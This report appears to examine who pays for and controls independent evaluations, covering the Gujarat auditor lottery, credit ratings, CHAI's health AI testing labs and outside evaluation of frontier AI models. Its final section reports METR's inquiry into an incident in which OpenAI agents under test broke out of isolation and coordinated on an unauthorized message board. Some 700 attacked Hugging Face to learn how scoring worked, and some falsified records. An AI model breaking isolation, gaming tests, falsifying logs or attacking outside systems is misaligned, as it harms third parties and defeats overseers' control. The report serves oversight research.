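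Collins doubted that the trial's results could be credible enough to influence anybody's decisions, and the director of NIAAA called it "irrevocably damaged", as MPR News (2018) reported. They were probably right, but ending the trial has left its question open. The National Academies' *New Report Reviews Evidence on Moderate Alcohol Consumption and Health Impacts* describes a later review in which no conclusion reached a high level of certainty. The review's committee thought such certainty was unlikely without a randomized trial. An institute that both the industry and its critics trusted might have been able to run one.

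### Who sets the threshold, the duration and the list of harms

Other tests can go wrong in the same way. Reed and colleagues describe how Johnson & Johnson knew by 1971 that its baby powder contained traces of tremolite, a form of asbestos. Company officials knew what levels a test could detect, chose not to issue a more sensitive method, and fought attempts by scientists and regulators to introduce one. A laboratory could follow the accepted method and report that it had found no asbestos, even though the method could only rule out asbestos above a level the company preferred. Johnson & Johnson went further than the alcohol researchers by also failing to report at least 12 independent tests that found asbestos. The company took the powder off the North American market in 2020 but maintains that the product is safe.

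Publishing the test plan in advance, a common remedy for biased research, only partly solves the problem. It stops researchers from changing the outcome measure after seeing the data, but the alcohol trial had a detailed plan that was itself biased. Someone who expects the opposite result needs to see the design while it can still change and have enough standing to get it changed.

The same choices arise when a developer tests whether an AI model could help a novice make a weapon. Someone must decide how much help counts as dangerous, how long the novices may work with the model, and which weapons to include. Suppose that 2 out of 20 novices complete a task without the model and 5 out of 20 complete it with the model. The success rate has more than doubled, but with groups this small the difference would not be statistically significant. The developer could then truthfully report no significant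 increase in risk. To guard against this, an evaluator can calculate beforehand the smallest increase the test could reliably detect and publish that figure with the result.

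## Who picks and pays the auditor: the Gujarat experiment

TERA's clients could take their next chemical to someone else, and most companies that need an audit can change auditors just as freely. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that took this freedom away from about half of 473 factories.

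### What a false report is worth

Suppose an auditor has found a violation and must decide whether to report it. Let *V* be the value of keeping the client and *d* the discount factor, meaning what a dollar from the next contract is worth today. The client rehires the auditor with probability *p* after a favorable report and *q* after an adverse one. By hiding the violation, the auditor gains

*d*(*p* − *q*)*V*.

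An auditor who cares only about money will report honestly if the expected penalty for lying (the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection) is at least this large.

To take invented figures, let *V* be $2 million, *d* 0.9, *p* 0.9 and *q* 0.4. The gain is then

0.9 × (0.9 − 0.4) × $2 million = $0.9 million.

If only 10 percent of false reports are caught, the penalty has to reach $9 million, or four and a half times what the client is worth. Many audit firms could not pay that, and a regulator might hesitate to demand it. Catching half of the false reports would reduce the necessary penalty to $1.8 million. Assigning auditors by lot removes the gain altogether, because the client's opinion no longer affects who gets the next job and *p* equals *q*. However, this model leaves out bribes, which a lottery does not prevent.

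The model may also understate the temptation, since other clients can see what an auditor reports. *Don't Make Me Look Bad* (Cowle and Rowe, 2022) studied American audit offices that had issued adverse opinions on clients' internal controls, the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate. Offices that issued more of these opinions grew more slowly, even in an analysis focused on clients that had not received one. An earlier version covered 885 offices over 13 years and found that fees grew about 8 percent less in the year after such a report, according to Accounting Today's *Companies penalize audit firms for flagging their own weaknesses*. The offices may have differed in other ways, but one would expect this pattern if companies avoid strict auditors.

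The best-known failure of company-paid evaluation is credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a pooled fund to pay AI evaluators, describes how it worked. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency went to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, investors relied on those ratings, and the securities lost their value when the housing market collapsed. Honest mistakes about house prices could explain part of this, but Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business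 at stake.

The auditing of carbon offsets, which companies buy to compensate for their own emissions, has a similar problem. University of Pennsylvania researchers examined 95 projects that had overstated their benefits, all of which auditors had approved (Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025)). The researchers chose projects that others had already flagged, so the figure doesn't show how often auditors fail. They blamed both economic incentives and "an unconscious bias" towards the client (Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025)). If they are right about the bias, heavier penalties alone will not solve the problem, because an auditor who believes a report is accurate has no reason to fear punishment for it.

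### How Gujarat's audits worked before

In 1995 farmers sued the state of Gujarat for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. In response, the High Court ordered outside audits of the most polluting plants, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a yearly report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

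As safeguards, the rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, required its teams to renew their certification every two years, and allowed the regulator to withdraw certification over false reports. But a reputation for leniency would still help a firm that had to leave one plant find work at another.

Prices suggest many auditors skipped part of the work. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees, or about $480, while a full audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and gave most of them only a cursory review. Industry groups asked the court to abolish the audits because the regulator did not follow up on them.

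### The four changes

The experiment covered 2009 and 2010 and included plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants in a new scheme and left 240 under the old one. The new scheme made four changes:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to accept the choice.
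- **Central payment.** A common pool paid the auditors, so a plant could not withhold the fee.
- **Fixed fees.** Each audit paid 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- **Checks on accuracy.** Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

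Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old scheme. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both arrangements.

### More honest reports

Under the old scheme, auditors seem to have made up many of their readings. The legal limit for suspended particles was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors reported 73 percent of plants as being between 75 and 100 percent of that limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. The colleges found only 19 percent of plants in that range. They found 59 percent over the limit, while the auditors had reported 7 percent.

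The first two rows of this table show the share of particle readings in that narrow range. The other rows show how much higher the share of compliant readings was in the auditors' reports than in the independent checks, in percentage points, calculated from the estimates of Duflo and colleagues.

| Measure | Old scheme | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just under the limit, auditors | 73% | 39% |
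| Particle readings just under the limit, independent checks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess compliance, all pollutants | 29 | 5 |
| Excess compliance, water pollutants | 27 | 11 |
| Excess compliance, air pollutants | 31 | −3 |

The new scheme reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 16 to 31 points, so the reduction is very unlikely to be due to chance. The small negative figure for air means auditors were slightly stricter than the colleges, but a gap of that size could be due to chance.

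Some firms worked under both schemes at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant it had been assigned at random than at a plant that had hired it, so the result can't be explained by better auditors joining the new scheme. The firms' honesty depended on the terms of their work, not just on staff training of the kind TERA relied on.

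### Somewhat cleaner factories

The researchers measured pollution at the plants again about six months after the last audits. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new scheme, with a confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.40. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, though that estimate narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5 percent level. Air pollution showed no clear change.

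The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. These plants also had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10 percent of cases when its own inspectors found a reading up to one and a half times the limit, but in over 70 percent when the reading was more than ten times the limit.

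The evidence is weaker for pollution than for reporting. A few very dirty plants under the old scheme account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme 1 percent of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11. The researchers had good reason to think those readings were real, since the plants had long records of violations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network behind the trial, describes a 28 percent cut in air and water pollutants, which makes the result sound more certain than it was, especially for air.

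Duflo and colleagues also roughly estimated the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of lower pollution at $7,300, but warned that both figures rested on strong assumptions.

### What the trial could not separate

Every plant in the new scheme got all the changes at once, and there were too few plants to test each change separately. The trial therefore can't show whether a lottery would have worked without the checks, or whether central payment adds anything once a lottery is in place.

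The researchers thought the changes depended on one another. Without checks, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, whatever the checks found. And an auditor whose fee didn't cover the work might skip the measurements, even if randomly assigned.

There is some evidence on the reform's individual parts. When accuracy began to affect pay, reported pollution under the new scheme rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. Something else could have changed at the start of that year, but the timing suggests that the bonus mattered. Under the old scheme, auditors also seem to have become more accurate when a college had recently checked one of their clients, though the researchers called this evidence tentative.

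The trial is also weak evidence about how a fund that industry pays for would work. The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so no plant could threaten to stop contributing, as the NFL did when it disliked NIH's choice of scientist. Assigning auditors prevents a company from rewarding or punishing a particular auditor, but companies that can leave a common fund still have power over everyone it pays.

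### Assignment after Gujarat

Gujarat's regulator approved the reforms in 2012, but the High Court did not consent until 2015. Software now assigns auditors across the state at random, and plants pay a fixed amount. But according to 3ie, on-site rechecking had not begun in 2019, and officials were reviewing the reports themselves. The officials gave no reason, though 3ie suggests that a lack of resources or the influence of existing auditors may have been obstacles. By the researchers' reasoning, omitting these checks makes side payments much less risky for plants and auditors.

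Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but did not adopt them. In August 2025, India's national government introduced rules that assign registered environmental auditors at random, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. If an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report prevails. This checks lenient auditors but not lenient officials, and outsiders may find it hard to tell which of the two was lenient because audit findings in India have rarely been public.

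Italy provides better evidence on the lottery itself. Mayors used to choose the auditors who oversaw their towns' budgets, but a random draw replaced this system between 2012 and 2015 as existing terms expired. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that switched early with towns that switched later. The share of auditors who got a second term fell from 57 percent to 1 percent. Towns' net budget surpluses rose by 8 percent and their debt repayments by 9 percent, mainly because they collected more property tax.

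The effects were larger where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term and could still hope for reappointment, and so had more reason to please the mayor. This fits the rehiring model, though Vannutelli considers the evidence only suggestive. New auditors also joined the pool and accounted for much of the improvement in small towns. Large towns could draw only from experienced auditors but improved too, so new entrants can't be the whole explanation. In December 2019 large municipalities regained the right to appoint the heads of their audit committees.

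The results from South Korea are less clear. Under a system introduced around 2019, companies choose their auditor for six years and then the regulator appoints one for three. Kim and Kim found better financial reporting under this system. *Three-Year Audit Quality under Periodic Designation* (2025) found that audit quality fell on average after the regulator appointed the auditor, but improved at companies that had kept the same auditor for at least six years. Research on Korea's earlier practice of appointing auditors for certain companies also conflicts. *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?* found less manipulation of earnings, while *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* (Bae, Choi and Kallapur, 2021) found no improvement in audits.

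One possible explanation is that a newly assigned auditor doesn't know the company. Duflo and colleagues anticipated this problem and suggested longer assignments when a client's books take a lot of work to learn. Vannutelli likewise found larger benefits when the assigned auditors had more expertise. A lottery therefore works better if only qualified auditors are in the draw and they stay long enough to use what they learn.

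### The conditions behind the result

In Gujarat, the law specified what to measure and set the pollution limits. A college could take the same reading at the same chimney a few days later, so large, repeated differences between its readings and an auditor's suggested that the auditor was careless or dishonest. Evaluators of AI models decide much more for themselves, so a second test can't identify a false report as easily unless the evaluators have agreed on the method beforehand.

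The trial also had plenty of auditors, with 42 firms in the first year and 34 in the second, and more wanted to join the new scheme than it could use. If only three or four organizations can test a frontier model, a developer will soon draw the same one again. An evaluator may also hope to sell the developer other services, which restores some of the incentive that the lottery removed. Barring evaluators from that work would help, but it might discourage some of the few qualified groups from taking part.

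Finally, the regulator could act on what it learned. In the year before the trial, about 10 percent of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once as a penalty. Without the threat of penalties, honest reports would have given the dirtiest plants much less reason to clean up.

Even with all these conditions in place, assigning auditors at random does not correct a badly designed test. If a randomly chosen team had run the alcohol trial with the same design, it would still have missed any increase in cancer.

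## The Coalition for Health AI and its testing laboratories

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is an American nonprofit that hospitals, universities and technology companies set up to agree on how to test AI in medicine. In 2024 it planned a national network of about 30 laboratories that would test medical AI tools and publish the results. Unlike with Gujarat's factories, no court or law required developers to take part, so the network depended on companies volunteering. CHAI gave up the plan in 2025, and that October the Trump administration accused it of acting as a regulator. The administration objected to CHAI's members and its ties to officials, and did not mention any test result.

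### Who belonged to it

Brian Anderson, a physician then at the research nonprofit MITRE, helped found the coalition in 2021, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. Its early members included Google, Microsoft and several leading hospitals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and two other federal offices sent observers, as Health IT Analytics' *Coalition for Health AI Releases Blueprint for Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* reports.

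The coalition became a nonprofit in March 2024, with Anderson as chief executive. CHAI (2024) named a board with seven voting members. Four came from Mayo Clinic, Duke, Johns Hopkins and Stanford, and the other three from Microsoft, a venture capital firm and a digital medicine society. Two federal officials sat on the board without a vote: Troy Tazbaz, who ran the FDA's digital health center, and Micky Tripathi, who coordinated health information technology for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department.

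CHAI also announced 24 founding partners. Twenty were nonprofits, mostly hospital systems, and the other four were Amazon, CVS Health, Google and Microsoft. Founding health systems pledged $1.25 million, according to an agreement that Fierce Healthcare obtained, and some start-ups agreed to share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. Five of CHAI's seven voting directors worked for founding partners, whereas the Health Effects Institute keeps its board separate from its sponsors. The government was visibly involved in the coalition but had little control over it, because no federal agency was a founding partner.

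### The plan for a national network

*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024), which appeared online in December 2023, proposed a public-private partnership to test health AI and produce reports that could be widely shared. Five of its nine authors became CHAI's chief executive or voting directors, and Tazbaz and Tripathi were two of the others. The paper also considered laboratories run by the government, companies or individual hospitals, and suggested starting with a small number, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*.

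In March 2024, Anderson expected about 30 laboratories to open that year. Some would be at member institutions such as Duke, Mayo and Stanford. He compared the plan to the car safety ratings in Consumer Reports. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs* reports that he promised "report cards in a registry for everyone to see".

These assurance laboratories would check a tool's accuracy, look for bias and compare its performance across groups of patients. They would also simulate its use in a hospital and monitor it after it went into service. CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI* said evaluation results would be publicly available and laboratories would have to meet ISO 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories, which would help keep them free of commercial conflicts.

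CHAI planned two kinds of public document. A report card would describe the testing in detail, and a model card, which CHAI compared to a nutrition label, would summarize the tool's purpose, performance and known risks for buyers. Under CHAI's later rules, the developer fills in the model card, with or without a laboratory's help, so a published card does not by itself show that an independent party tested the tool.

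Thirty-two sites were candidates for certification by autumn 2024, and Anderson said the first two would be announced by the end of the year. But when about 80 people from member organizations met in Las Vegas that October, they were still discussing who the laboratories' customers would be and who would pay. Anderson also expected members to want standard methods, so that a developer could not pick the laboratory likely to give the most favorable result (Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI floats draft framework to certify AI assurance labs*).

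### How a test would work

In May 2025, CHAI certified its first testing provider, a partnership between the software company BeeKeeperAI and two medical schools, Mount Sinai's in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. It began with tools for chronic heart failure. The certification rules are in Hill (2025), *CHAI Assurance Service Provider Certification Handbook*.

Suppose a company has a model that predicts which heart failure patients will get worse. The company decides whether to submit the model for testing, writes the statistical plan, defines what the model is supposed to do and specifies the patient data. The data must be able to prove the company's claims "to the satisfaction of their customers", which gives the company some reason to set a demanding test.

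The medical schools then quote a price for the data, and the company pays. BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, Michael Blum, said that a simple test might take a week or two and would not be particularly expensive, while a model that needed scans and genetic data would cost more. The schools select records and attest that they match the company's specification. BeeKeeperAI runs the model on these records, with names removed, in a secure system that protects the patients' data and the company's software.

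The provider must use CHAI's testing methods if CHAI has published any for that kind of tool, but the handbook also says that the performance report must meet "defined parameters approved by the model developer". The developer then decides whether anyone else sees the results, and CHAI receives them only if the developer agrees in writing. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reports that a spokesperson confirmed vendors could choose whether and when to publish.

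This falls well short of the public results CHAI had promised. The handbook bans selective reporting of data and payments tied to a particular outcome, but a company can obey both rules and still keep an entire bad report private. If it can also go to several laboratories, honest testing at each one may not help much. Suppose a poor model has a 10 percent chance of passing any one test by luck. The chance that it passes at least one of five independent tests is

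1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, or 41 percent.

The company could publish that one result and say truthfully that a certified laboratory had produced it. A public list of every test, including unfinished and unfavorable ones, would show what the company had left out.

CHAI let vendors decide whether to publish their results. Vendors can refuse testing, and may well do so if a bad result will become public. Even so, the first provider had no models in testing and none waiting when it opened. Blum said that some start-ups were not ready, and that for others already beginning to sell a product, another validation "could create waves".

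Mount Sinai, one of the schools supplying the data, had also invested in the testing company, BeeKeeperAI. The 2024 draft rules would have required checks that laboratories had no financial connection to developers, Healthcare Dive reported. Mount Sinai's investment does not necessarily break that rule, but it gives the school a stake in attracting more customers. CHAI's conflict-of-interest policy relied largely on disclosure. A provider would receive a written warning for a first violation and lose its certification for a third, but could reapply after a year.

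### An advantage for large companies and hospitals

Critics, including a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in health start-ups, feared that established companies would use the laboratories to keep start-ups out. Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks, a Republican physician from Iowa, told an FDA official at a hearing that the arrangement "does not pass the smell test". She pointed out that Google and Microsoft were members of CHAI, and said that Mayo Clinic had more than 200 AI deployments and employed some of CHAI's leaders.

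In late 2024 she and three other House Republicans objected to the possibility of fee-charging laboratories made up of competing companies, according to Fox's *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*. The worry had some basis, because John Halamka, who chaired CHAI's board and ran Mayo Clinic's technology platform, had said that Mayo's own laboratory tested both commercial algorithms and ones Mayo had developed. A start-up might therefore have to pay a rival to evaluate its product.

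Michael Pencina, a board member from Duke, replied that large technology companies had only one of the board's seven votes and that CHAI had hundreds of start-up members. His count was right, but he didn't mention that people from large medical institutions, some of which also develop AI, held four votes. Start-ups had some representation on the board, since one of those four directors had founded an AI company and the board's venture capitalist chaired an advisory group for start-ups.

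BeeKeeperAI's secure system partly addressed the objection, because a hospital could supply test data without receiving a competitor's software. In February 2025 the head of the national association of community health centers joined the board (CHAI's *Coalition for Health AI Announces New Board Member* (2025)). This gave small clinics representation but did less for small developers. The network did too little testing to provide good evidence on whether it would have treated start-ups unfairly.

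### Regulators on an industry body's board

The FDA decides whether many medical devices, including some AI tools, can go on sale in the United States. Having one of its officials on CHAI's board raised concerns that the official might become too close to companies the agency regulates, and that CHAI might appear to have the agency's authority behind it.

FDA commissioner Robert Califf said at CHAI's launch in March 2024 that overseeing health AI was "too large to be contained within the FDA" and that the agency would look to CHAI for an approach to regulating generative AI. On June 18, Republican lawmakers wrote to the FDA, warning it against outsourcing its responsibilities to groups like CHAI. They asked how the laboratories' role would differ from the agency's approval of devices.

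The FDA answered that it regularly worked with industry groups. Pencina said that the two officials had the necessary government approval to serve and that CHAI had no interest in pushing a particular regulation. But in early July, about two weeks after the letter, Fierce Healthcare confirmed that both officials had left the board. Tripathi said his new job as the department's chief AI officer could create conflicts. The FDA said there was "no longer a need to engage at that level". Neither Tripathi nor the FDA mentioned the letter. The timing suggests that it played a part, although Tripathi's new job was also a good reason to leave.

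The officials' departure did little to clarify the relationship. In September HHS's deputy secretary, Andrea Palm, announced that the department would work with industry on "delivering a national network of assurance labs". Fierce Healthcare called the announcement a mistake, and Anderson said he did not know what it meant. In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, an HHS plan cited the paper that Tazbaz and Tripathi had helped write and raised the possibility of new rules to support public-private testing. CHAI still had no regulatory power, but companies had some reason to think that its tests might become hard to avoid.

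Guston's theory would require CHAI to be accountable to the government, but the FDA's nonvoting seat did little to achieve this. The seat linked the FDA to CHAI's decisions without giving it the power to block bad ones, so critics could blame the agency for a body it did not control.

### Faults that a central test would miss

Medical AI can work well in one hospital and badly in another. Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) gives the example of an algorithm trained on patients in Boston that may not work in Santa Fe, New Mexico. Califf said that hospitals need to validate a tool in the situation where they will use it. A tool's performance can also change after testing if its software or input data changes.

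A tool that recognizes a disease equally well everywhere can still be much less useful in some places. Suppose it catches 80 percent of cases and wrongly flags 10 percent of healthy patients. The table shows the results among 1,000 patients at two imaginary hospitals.

| Share of patients with the disease | Correct alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 160 | 80 | 67 percent |
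| 2 percent | 16 | 98 | 14 percent |

Doctors at the second hospital might soon start ignoring the alerts. Even if a national test measured the tool's accuracy correctly, its report might not warn them of this unless it explained how the results depended on local patients.

CHAI had always said that its laboratories would complement local checks. Anderson said in March 2024 that hospitals needed both, and he planned 30 sites across the country partly to cover different populations. But the first provider could not test a tool on a particular hospital's patients, and in May 2025 CHAI's certification pipeline had no sites in the Southwest, which includes Santa Fe.

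Anderson eventually accepted much of the criticism. He said CHAI had assumed that doctors and nurses most wanted tests before a hospital bought a tool, but that they cared more about monitoring it afterwards. One large hospital had told him that overseeing a few models already cost it millions of dollars a year. He called the laboratory plan a misstep and said it had collapsed near the start of President Trump's second term. Yet CHAI certified BeeKeeperAI months later, and in June 2025 Anderson was still telling members that "the assurance labs are not dead". An executive who had worked closely with CHAI told Fierce Healthcare that its direction had not been clear to members.

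### The break with the Trump administration

CHAI seemed at first to be on good terms with the new administration. Anderson met its transition team and several parts of HHS, and attended a White House event on AI in July 2025. Around the start of October, HHS deputy secretary Jim O'Neill told Politico that CHAI could become a "cartel" that start-ups felt they had to join. He added, "They don't speak for us" (Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*). Gizmodo reported that he also said nobody should feel forced to let competitors analyze their work.

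O'Neill and the new FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, went further in a Washington Examiner article, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They accused the Biden administration of "regulatory outsourcing" and said CHAI's ties to that administration made impartial guidance impossible. They also ruled out federal money for assurance laboratories. On October 8 their boss, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., praised the article and wrote that CHAI must not build a "regulatory cartel", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*.

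Some of this was exaggerated. O'Neill and Makary wrote that HHS had given CHAI the power to regulate start-ups, which it had not. They also complained about Biden officials on the board, who had left 15 months earlier and never had a vote. CHAI replied that its work was voluntary and that its roughly 3,000 members included start-ups and small providers. Amazon and Microsoft, the companies at the center of the dispute, still left, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer gave up his board seat. Anderson said no hospitals or other care providers had left, and that several had joined.

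The new administration also disliked regulation in general and had political reasons to attack a Biden-era project, so a different board might not have satisfied it. CHAI had already abandoned the laboratories before the attack. Still, the quarrel shows that a body can lose one side's trust through its membership before it has published a contested result. The Health Effects Institute's first board members helped its reputation, whereas CHAI's early choices gave its opponents an argument. Good test results might have helped CHAI answer them, but it had hardly any.

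### What CHAI does now

CHAI now concentrates on helping hospitals manage AI tools. It recruited companies that sell software for this purpose and certified some of them. In February 2026 one of those companies, Signal1, told Fierce Healthcare that CHAI had asked its partners to stop calling themselves certified. CHAI has since described them as part of a broader partner program. In January 2026 CHAI still planned a public registry of model cards, but it told Minnesota officials that vendors would share only what they could without compromising their intellectual property.

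CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, issued guidance on responsible AI use in September 2025 and followed it with detailed playbooks in 2026. The Joint Commission also began certifying health organizations for their management of AI. That program does not evaluate individual AI products, as the law firm Hooper Lundy notes, so it does not replace the laboratories. The American Heart Association has been working on a laboratory for AI tools that predict heart disease, a smaller version of the original idea.

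In July 2026 CHAI began a program to help public health agencies evaluate generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026). In August it set up a group on the cybersecurity risks that frontier models pose to health organizations (Hughes, *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

Demand for evaluation has outlasted the laboratories. In June 2026, HHS officials said that the health sector wanted the department's help evaluating AI tools, according to *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* (Olsen, 2026). Several states are setting up sandboxes, which are supervised programs for trying out health AI. In *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026), published on December 2, Anderson says that the industry's biggest obstacle is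 the lack of proof that these tools work.

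## How outsiders evaluate frontier AI models today

Companies that build frontier models can mostly decide which outsiders test their models, much as medical AI vendors could under CHAI. Frontier model companies began to offer deeper access in the second half of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. Anthropic and OpenAI then promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices.

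### The evaluators and their terms

Two government bodies test frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI began building its team in November 2023 to give governments evidence about the safety of frontier models, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it was among the first companies to sign such agreements.

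Microsoft has also agreed to let both bodies help test its frontier models and safeguards, according to its announcement, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. The company argues that only such institutes and their partner agencies have the national security expertise this work needs. But the announcement leaves out who pays, how long a test lasts and whether Microsoft can edit or delay the results, so outsiders can't tell how independent the tests are.

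Among private evaluators, the nonprofit METR has worked with several of the largest developers. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally might act against their developers' intentions. METR has also reviewed risk reports that Anthropic wrote about itself. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers its August investigation of the break-in.

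METR's policy is to accept free computing credits from developers but no payment for its assessments. It can afford to refuse payment because it raises money from other sources. METR reported commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic has agreed to this arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026) and with METR (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI has started more limited pilots, including one with Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, and one with Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*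 (2026) set out the terms of these two pilots.

In every arrangement below, the developer chose to give the evaluators access. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out as it works on a task.

| Evaluator and developer | Who pays | Access | Time | Control over the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | No fee | Each company's most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought | Four weeks, February to March 2026 | METR noted any redactions important to its conclusions |
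| METR at OpenAI, after the break-in | No fee, but about $400,000 in computing credits | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, and interviews | Six days on site | OpenAI could redact nonpublic information |
| METR at Anthropic | No fee | "Employee-like" | Began in October 2026 | METR will publish its results |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's | Investment planned over five years | No reporting standard yet |
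| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI supplies tools and computing | Selected models, training records and staff | Four months, with a team of six | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Six weeks from early December 2026 | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
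| CAISI and the AI Security Institute at Microsoft | Not announced | Joint testing of frontier models and safeguards | Not announced | Not announced |

Even this much openness is recent. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* said that access to nonpublic information usually depended on one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely saw. It proposed four levels of assurance and placed the best current practice at the lowest. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out major deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

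### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI had invited the investigators and let them publish these findings even though they were embarrassing for the company.

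On July 29 METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had received and whether they tried to hide what they did. Six resembled questions METR had published the day before in a post on how to investigate such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehavior. The question is reasonable, though a yes would shift some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the test.

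The agreement left out several questions from METR's earlier post: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behavior. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI set the period under review as June 26 to July 13. OpenAI reported that agents had used unauthorized message boards during training since May and kept compromising its systems after July 13. METR could therefore explain one episode in detail, but not how the problem began or whether OpenAI had fixed it.

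The team consisted of two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. At first they worked mainly from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample can show how an attack worked, but it overstates how many agents took part. After METR pointed out gaps in its drafts, OpenAI invited the team back twice and added 1,196 transcripts, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The added transcripts greatly improved the evidence, but OpenAI could have declined to provide them.

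METR could not run the main model involved, an unreleased one that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident. It also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but it could request data and spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. It could check some of what OpenAI told it against outside evidence. For example, Hugging Face reported cutting off the agents' access on July 13, the date OpenAI gave for the last meaningful attack.

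Three people could not read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, relying heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. METR warned that its AI agents had much worse judgment than human researchers and that the agents' work was hard to check. One automated search found 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, in which an agent had falsified part of the record, but it missed several cases that the team found in other ways. OpenAI also limited how fast METR could use the model, though it raised the limit tenfold between the first and third visits.

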